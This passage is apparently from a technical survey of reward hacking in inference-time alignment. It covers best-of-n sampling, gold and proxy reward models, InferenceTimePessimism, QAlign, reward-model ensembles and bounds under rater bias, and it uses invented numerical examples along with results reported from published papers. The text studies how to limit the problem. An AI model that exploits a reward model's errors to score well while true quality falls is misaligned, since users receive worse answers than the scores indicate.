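Tens or hundreds of queries are too few to show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure (at 95% confidence). Twenty such outputs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. The methods in this section also choose queries to find good outputs rather than to sample typical ones, so their queries don't count toward the 3,000. And a comparison records only which response is better, not whether either is acceptable.

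A short session also can't show that a preference is stable. UserAlign never repeats a pair, which saves questions but leaves no direct check on whether the user would choose the same way twice. If a user reverses 10% of choices when asked again, five repeated questions have only a 41% chance of catching a single reversal. Reaching 95% takes 29 repeated questions, more than the whole dinner session contained. Repeats within a few minutes also can't show whether the person will want the same thing next week.

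## Does a cap on queries prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when the score from an imperfect reward model rises while true quality stalls or falls. In best-of-n sampling, a cap on reward calls helps protect against this, because a method that can make only a few calls has little chance of finding the responses that the reward model overrates. A cap on human labels has the opposite effect, because a reward model trained on fewer labels makes more mistakes that any method can exploit.

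An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a reward model scores almost every response correctly but gives its top score to a rare kind of terrible response, three standard deviations below average in quality. The quality of all other responses is normally distributed. Best-of-n then returns a terrible response whenever the *n* samples include one. The table gives the average true quality of the returned response, in standard deviations, for a reward model that wrongly gives its top score to 1 response in 1,000 and for one trained on fewer labels that does so for 1 in 100.

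| Reward calls per prompt | Flaw on 1 in 1,000 | Flaw on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 256 | 1.5 | −2.6 |
| 1,024 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

A cap of 64 calls works well with the better reward model, but with the worse one it already leaves users with slightly worse answers than no selection. True quality falls when the highest scores are due mostly to error. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, true quality would keep rising with *n*, only more slowly.

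How well a cap on calls protects against reward hacking also depends on the method. Best-of-*n* can't make any response more than *n* times as likely as it was under the base model, so with 16 calls, a flaw found in 1 in 1,000 base-model responses would appear in at most 1.6% of responses. Policy training has no such per-call limit, because each update builds on the previous ones. In the repeated best-of-2 scheme of Sessa and colleagues, ten rounds that each perfectly doubled the effective *n* would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, and the flaw would appear in 64% of responses, although no prompt needs more than three calls at a time. In general, the more a method improves with each reward call, the less a cap on calls protects against the reward model's errors.

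### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring this decline with people would take fresh human labels at every value of *n*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model as a simulated rater. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the change in true quality. Most simulated raters in later work derive from this design.

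The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the gold score peaks at about *n* = 43, and the whole gain is gone by about *n* = 180,000. The decline can therefore be so gradual that a developer who tests only a few values of *n* misses it.

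Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and suffered less from over-optimisation. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In a set-up like this one, a developer who stopped at 1,000 to save labels would therefore have a proxy hardly worth optimising. The threshold comes from random pairs labelled by one consistent judge, so it may not apply to carefully chosen comparisons or to real raters.

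For policies trained with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how errors in the proxy reduce quality. The optimal policy weights responses by e^{r/λ}, where r is the proxy's score and λ is the penalty strength. Overrating a response by 2 points therefore multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored responses, by 7.4 at λ = 1 and by about 3,000 at λ = 0.25. The number of reward calls doesn't appear in this calculation, so a run with 50,000 calls and a weak penalty can exploit the reward model more than a run with 200,000 calls and a strong one.

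### The loss that extra reward calls can't remove

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good a response any method can find when the reward model is imperfect and calls are unlimited. In their framework, each query draws a response from the base model and returns its reward-model score and its probability. The number of queries, *n*, is therefore both the number of responses sampled and the number scored.

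Two further quantities describe the difficulty of a prompt. The reward error ε² is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over the base model's responses. The coverage *C* measures how far the base model is from some better policy π\*:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If π\* picks at random from the best 1% of the base model's responses, it makes each of them 100 times as likely, and *C* is 100. A larger *C* means good responses are rarer.

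Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there is a worst case in which its average true reward falls short of π\*'s by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds for values of *C* from 16 up, because ε² is an average over everything the base model writes, while π\* uses only a small part of it. If all the error lies in the best 1% of responses, the squared error there is 100 times the average. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, even with an ε of only 0.02, the typical error among the top responses could then be 0.2, and the unavoidable loss is 0.05. Extra reward calls don't help, because the reward model would give the same wrong scores again.

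Only a more accurate reward model or a better base model lowers this floor. If ε² is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, as squared estimation errors often are, four times as many labels halve the floor. So the cap on labels limits the quality any method can guarantee, and the cap on calls limits how close a method can get to that quality.

### Why best-of-n needs a tuned n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the loss by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

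$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where *R*_max is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that none of the *n* responses is good enough, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second covers reward hacking. Best-of-n can make an overrated response up to *n* times as likely, so this term grows with *n* and eventually dominates.

The best compromise is an *n* proportional to (*C*/ε)^{2/3}. If ε is eight times as large, *n* should be a quarter of what it was. A developer who cuts the labelling budget should therefore cut *n* too, rather than try to make up for a worse reward model with more samples. Finding the right *n* is hard, because *C* and ε differ from prompt to prompt and nobody knows either.

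Even with the ideal *n*, the loss of best-of-n doesn't always reach the floor. In the worst case, it shrinks only as the cube root of *C*ε², while the floor shrinks as the square root, so reducing ε² by a factor of 100 lowers the floor tenfold but the loss only about 4.6-fold. This gap arises when π\* makes a few responses far more likely and most others only slightly more likely. If π\* raises the probability of all its chosen responses by the same factor, as in the 1% example, best-of-n with a tuned *n* comes within a logarithmic factor of the floor.

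### InferenceTimePessimism: limiting how far one response can rise

In best-of-n, *n* controls both how widely the method searches and how much it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to draw a response from the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta},\, 0\right\}$$

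where *r̂* is the reward model's score, β sets the level of caution, and the cut-off τ makes the probabilities add up to one. The procedure has three steps:

1. The base model writes *n* responses and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm finds the cut-off at which the average of the factor max{(*r̂* − τ)/β, 0} over these responses equals 1.
3. It goes through a second batch of *n* responses one by one and accepts each with probability (*r̂* − τ)/(*R*_max − τ), or never if the score is below the cut-off. The user gets the first accepted response.

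The experiments save calls by using the same batch for both purposes. Suppose four equally likely responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, the cut-off is 1.67, and the method returns them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-n with many samples would almost always return the response that scores 4, which is the right choice only if that score is accurate.

A response's probability rises in proportion to its score above the cut-off, which limits the damage from any single error. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become at most 11 times as likely. A flaw that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses would therefore reach at most about 1.1% of users, whether the method draws 100 responses or a million. A KL penalty with the same β could make a response up to e^{10} (about 22,000) times as likely.

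With the right β, the method's loss matches the floor up to a constant factor. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large *n*, a property Huang and colleagues call being scaling-monotonic. True quality can still fall somewhat as *n* grows if it starts out better than guaranteed. The method takes more calls than best-of-n to get there, roughly 1/ε compared with ε^{−2/3}. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 calls compared with 22, so a strict cap on reward calls could rule the method out. The developer also still has to tune β, because its ideal value depends on *C* and ε.

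### What happened on school mathematics

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues could measure true quality by checking the answers. They used Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini as the base model, four reward models of different sizes, and 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
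|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

The two algorithms differ clearly only with the smallest reward model. With that model, best-of-8,192 produced worse answers than no selection, while InferenceTimePessimism prevented this harm but barely improved on no selection. Changing the reward model had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. Results on two other sets of questions were similar, with most differences within the margin of error.

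The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers picked its best β but left best-of-n at 8,192 samples. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose with *n* before it fell, so a developer who had stopped earlier would have seen a gain. Huang and colleagues suspect that their method shows less of its advantage on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The ideal policy for such a task picks evenly among the correct responses, and a tuned best-of-n already does well in that case. They expect larger differences where quality is a matter of degree, such as in the reasoning behind an answer.

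### The case for best-of-n when win rate is the goal

Block returned to the question a year later with Sriraman and reached a more favourable verdict on best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that average reward is often the wrong measure, because raters only say which of two responses is better. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes ε² without changing which response best-of-n returns. They therefore measure quality by win rate over the base model. They measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, by how often its ranking of two random base model responses differs from the true ranking, counting a tie in only one of the rankings as half a disagreement.

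In these terms, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than about

$$\min_M \big\{\, M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M \,\big\}$$

where 𝓔_M is the part of π\*'s probability that exceeds *M* times the base model's. A policy that picks from the best 1% never exceeds 100 times, so 𝓔₁₀₀ is zero. Best-of-n with a tuned *n* matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, and it also uses about as few samples as any method can.

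The two papers' mathematical results are consistent, but their measures weight rare responses differently. The worst case for average reward involves extremely good responses that the base model seldom writes. A method that misses them loses a lot of average reward but little win rate, because even an extremely good response can win each comparison only once. Similarly, a dangerous answer counts as one loss, just like a slightly clumsy one. Win rate may well be the better measure for a chatbot's style, but the earlier result is more relevant where a few answers could do serious harm.

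Under the new measure, too large an *n* still causes reward hacking, because the loss of best-of-n contains a term that grows as *n*·ε_pw. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing *n* responses and returning a random one from the top *n*/*M*. With *M* = 16, this is ordinary best-of-16 when *n* is 16, and it returns one of the top 100 responses when *n* is 1,600. In the invented example with a flaw on 1 response in 1,000, true quality under this method would level off at about 1.9 standard deviations as *n* grew, whereas under best-of-n it peaks at about 2.0 and then falls sharply.

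This rule needs no cut-off calculation or second batch, but someone still has to choose *M*. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's loss in win rate can be any number of times larger than their rule's. This is again a worst-case result, and the paper contains no experiments. Its guarantees are also too weak to set *n* in practice. If a reward model gets 10% of comparisons wrong, *n*·ε_pw reaches 1 at *n* = 10, so the bound allows a loss of 100% of the win rate. Best-of-16 with such a reward model may still work well, because real errors don't all fall where they would do the most harm.

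The guarantee weakens further if the opponent is a model other than the base model. For each response, take the opponent's probability of writing it divided by the base model's. The error term is multiplied by the largest of these ratios, which could be very large for a much stronger opponent that often writes things the base model almost never would.

### QAlign: sampling instead of taking the maximum

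Another way to stop extra calls from increasing reward hacking is to fix the target distribution in advance. QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, aims for the familiar tilted distribution, in which each base probability is multiplied by e^{r/β}. It gets there by revising one response again and again:

1. The base model writes a response *y*, and the reward model scores it.
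2. The algorithm picks a random position in *y* and keeps everything before it. The base model writes a new ending, which gives *y′*.
3. The reward model scores *y′*, which replaces *y* with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\; e^{(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\right\}$$

4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the final answer that occurred most often wins.

The bars denote length, and the length ratio corrects for the random choice of position. If the two responses are equally long and β is 0.5, the algorithm always accepts a higher-scoring response and accepts one that scores 1 point lower 14% of the time. For open-ended tasks, where no two responses give the same final answer, the algorithm returns the response that shares the most words with the others.

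Each revision takes one reward call but rewrites only about half of the response on average, so QAlign generates roughly half as much text as best-of-n with the same number of calls. The revisions must run one after another, though, so a thousand of them would be too slow for a user waiting for a response.

More calls bring QAlign closer to a fixed target distribution, but they change the target of best-of-n. Under Faria and Smith's approximation for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 behaves roughly like a tilted distribution with β = 0.62σ, and best-of-1,024 like one with β = 0.32σ. Increasing *n* therefore makes best-of-n rely more heavily on the reward model's scores.

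Faria and Smith tested QAlign on a version of Tülu 3 8B that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Their reward model was trained on general preference data. Each method used 1,024 responses per question, and the five benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 (harder problems) | Average of five benchmarks |
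|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 74.3% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 86.3% | 49.4% | 62.3% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 85.2% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| QAlign | 87.8% | 58.0% | 67.1% |
| Majority vote with the DPO-trained version | 87.9% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

QAlign beats best-of-n by nearly 14 points, but a plain majority vote, which makes no reward calls, beats it by about 9. The reward model therefore adds only about 5 points through QAlign, and only 1.5 on GSM8K. Best-of-n was also well past its peak at 1,024 samples. In a separate GSM8K experiment with a reward model trained for mathematics, best-of-n did better than QAlign at first, before its error rate began to rise. A developer with a good reward model and a limit of a few dozen calls might therefore still prefer best-of-n.

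Faria and Smith also tried that mathematical reward model on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant details. The reward model was less reliable there. QAlign kept improving with more calls but only matched majority voting in the end.

A fixed target stops the decline but doesn't guarantee that the target is good. If the reward model's score for a response is 5 points too high and β is 0.5, the tilted distribution makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as an equally good, correctly scored response with the same base probability. The revisions would then tend to get stuck on that response, and it would get most of the votes. Faria and Smith chose β so that the algorithm accepted about half of the revisions on 128 GSM8K examples. This keeps the algorithm from getting stuck on those examples but doesn't measure the reward model's errors.

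### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models overrate different responses, averaging their scores makes each error smaller. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy trains on the average of *k* reward models, the gap between its expected true reward and that of a policy trained on the perfect reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. Compared with using one model, using four halves the gap, and using a hundred reduces it to a tenth.

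Each response then takes *k* reward calls, so under a cap on calls an ensemble competes with extra samples. Suppose a prompt has a budget of 64 calls, which can pay for 64 responses scored by one model or 16 scored by four. If quality and errors are normally distributed and the models' errors are independent, the average true gain in standard deviations is:

| Size of one model's errors | 64 responses, one model | 16 responses, four models |
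|---|---|---|
| Same spread as quality | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Twice the spread of quality | 1.05 | 1.25 |

An ensemble is thus worth the calls it uses when each reward model is poor, which is likely when labels are scarce. It also needs only a quarter as many responses here, which helps if generating them takes a lot of compute.

The proof assumes that each reward model is right on average, so that their errors cancel. Models trained on the same few thousand labels violate this assumption if the labels are misleading or leave out some kind of response. The models would then all overrate the same things, and adding more wouldn't remove the shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

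### When the raters are biased

The shared errors that are hardest to remove come from the raters. If people tend to prefer confident medical advice to correct advice, a reward model trained on their labels learns that preference, and with more labels it learns the preference more accurately. The corrections for biased AI judges don't help either, because they treat human labels as the truth.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many labels it takes to overcome such a bias. A share α of contexts, here prompts, has biased labels. The proof compares two possible worlds, in which opposite responses are better on those prompts. In one world, a label favours the truly better response with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. (This ε is the size of the rater bias, not the reward error of Huang and colleagues.) Choosing wrongly on the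 biased prompts reduces the average reward over all prompts by γ. For any learner with *n* queries, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is then at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

Here *n*α is the expected number of labels on biased prompts, and κ is the most information one such label can provide about which world is the true one. When ε = 0.1, κ is 0.081. If 1% of prompts are biased, about 10 of 1,000 labels will be on biased prompts, so the bound falls to 44% of its starting value. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,700 labels.

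According to Gaikwad, a "calibration oracle" that identifies the biased prompts would remove most of the difficulty. The learner could then request labels only for those prompts and take a majority vote over them. With ε = 0.1, about 150 labels would reduce the expected loss to 5% of γ. Finding 150 biased prompts means looking through about 15,000, and without the oracle, a developer would have to buy labels for all of them.

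This working paper invites critique and its figures are still placeholders, but its set-up has a serious problem. Suppose raters choose response A over response B 60% of the time. This could happen because A is better, or because B is better but bias leads raters to choose it only 40% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, so we can't tell which response is better, however many labels we collect. The formula remains a valid lower bound, but the true loss never falls. The majority vote also fails, because it picks A in both cases. The exponential decline would describe labels that are weak rather than biased, favouring the better response 60% of the time whether that is A or B.

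Knowing which prompts are affected would still help if the developer had a trustworthy source of judgments for them. If experts pick the better response 90% of the time, about 10 expert labels on the biased prompts would tell the two worlds apart with 95% confidence, by the same majority-vote formula. Real biases vary from prompt to prompt, so the number would be higher, but it could still be a small fraction of the ordinary labelling budget. A developer with no better judge can only optimise less on those prompts, with a smaller *n* or a stronger KL penalty.
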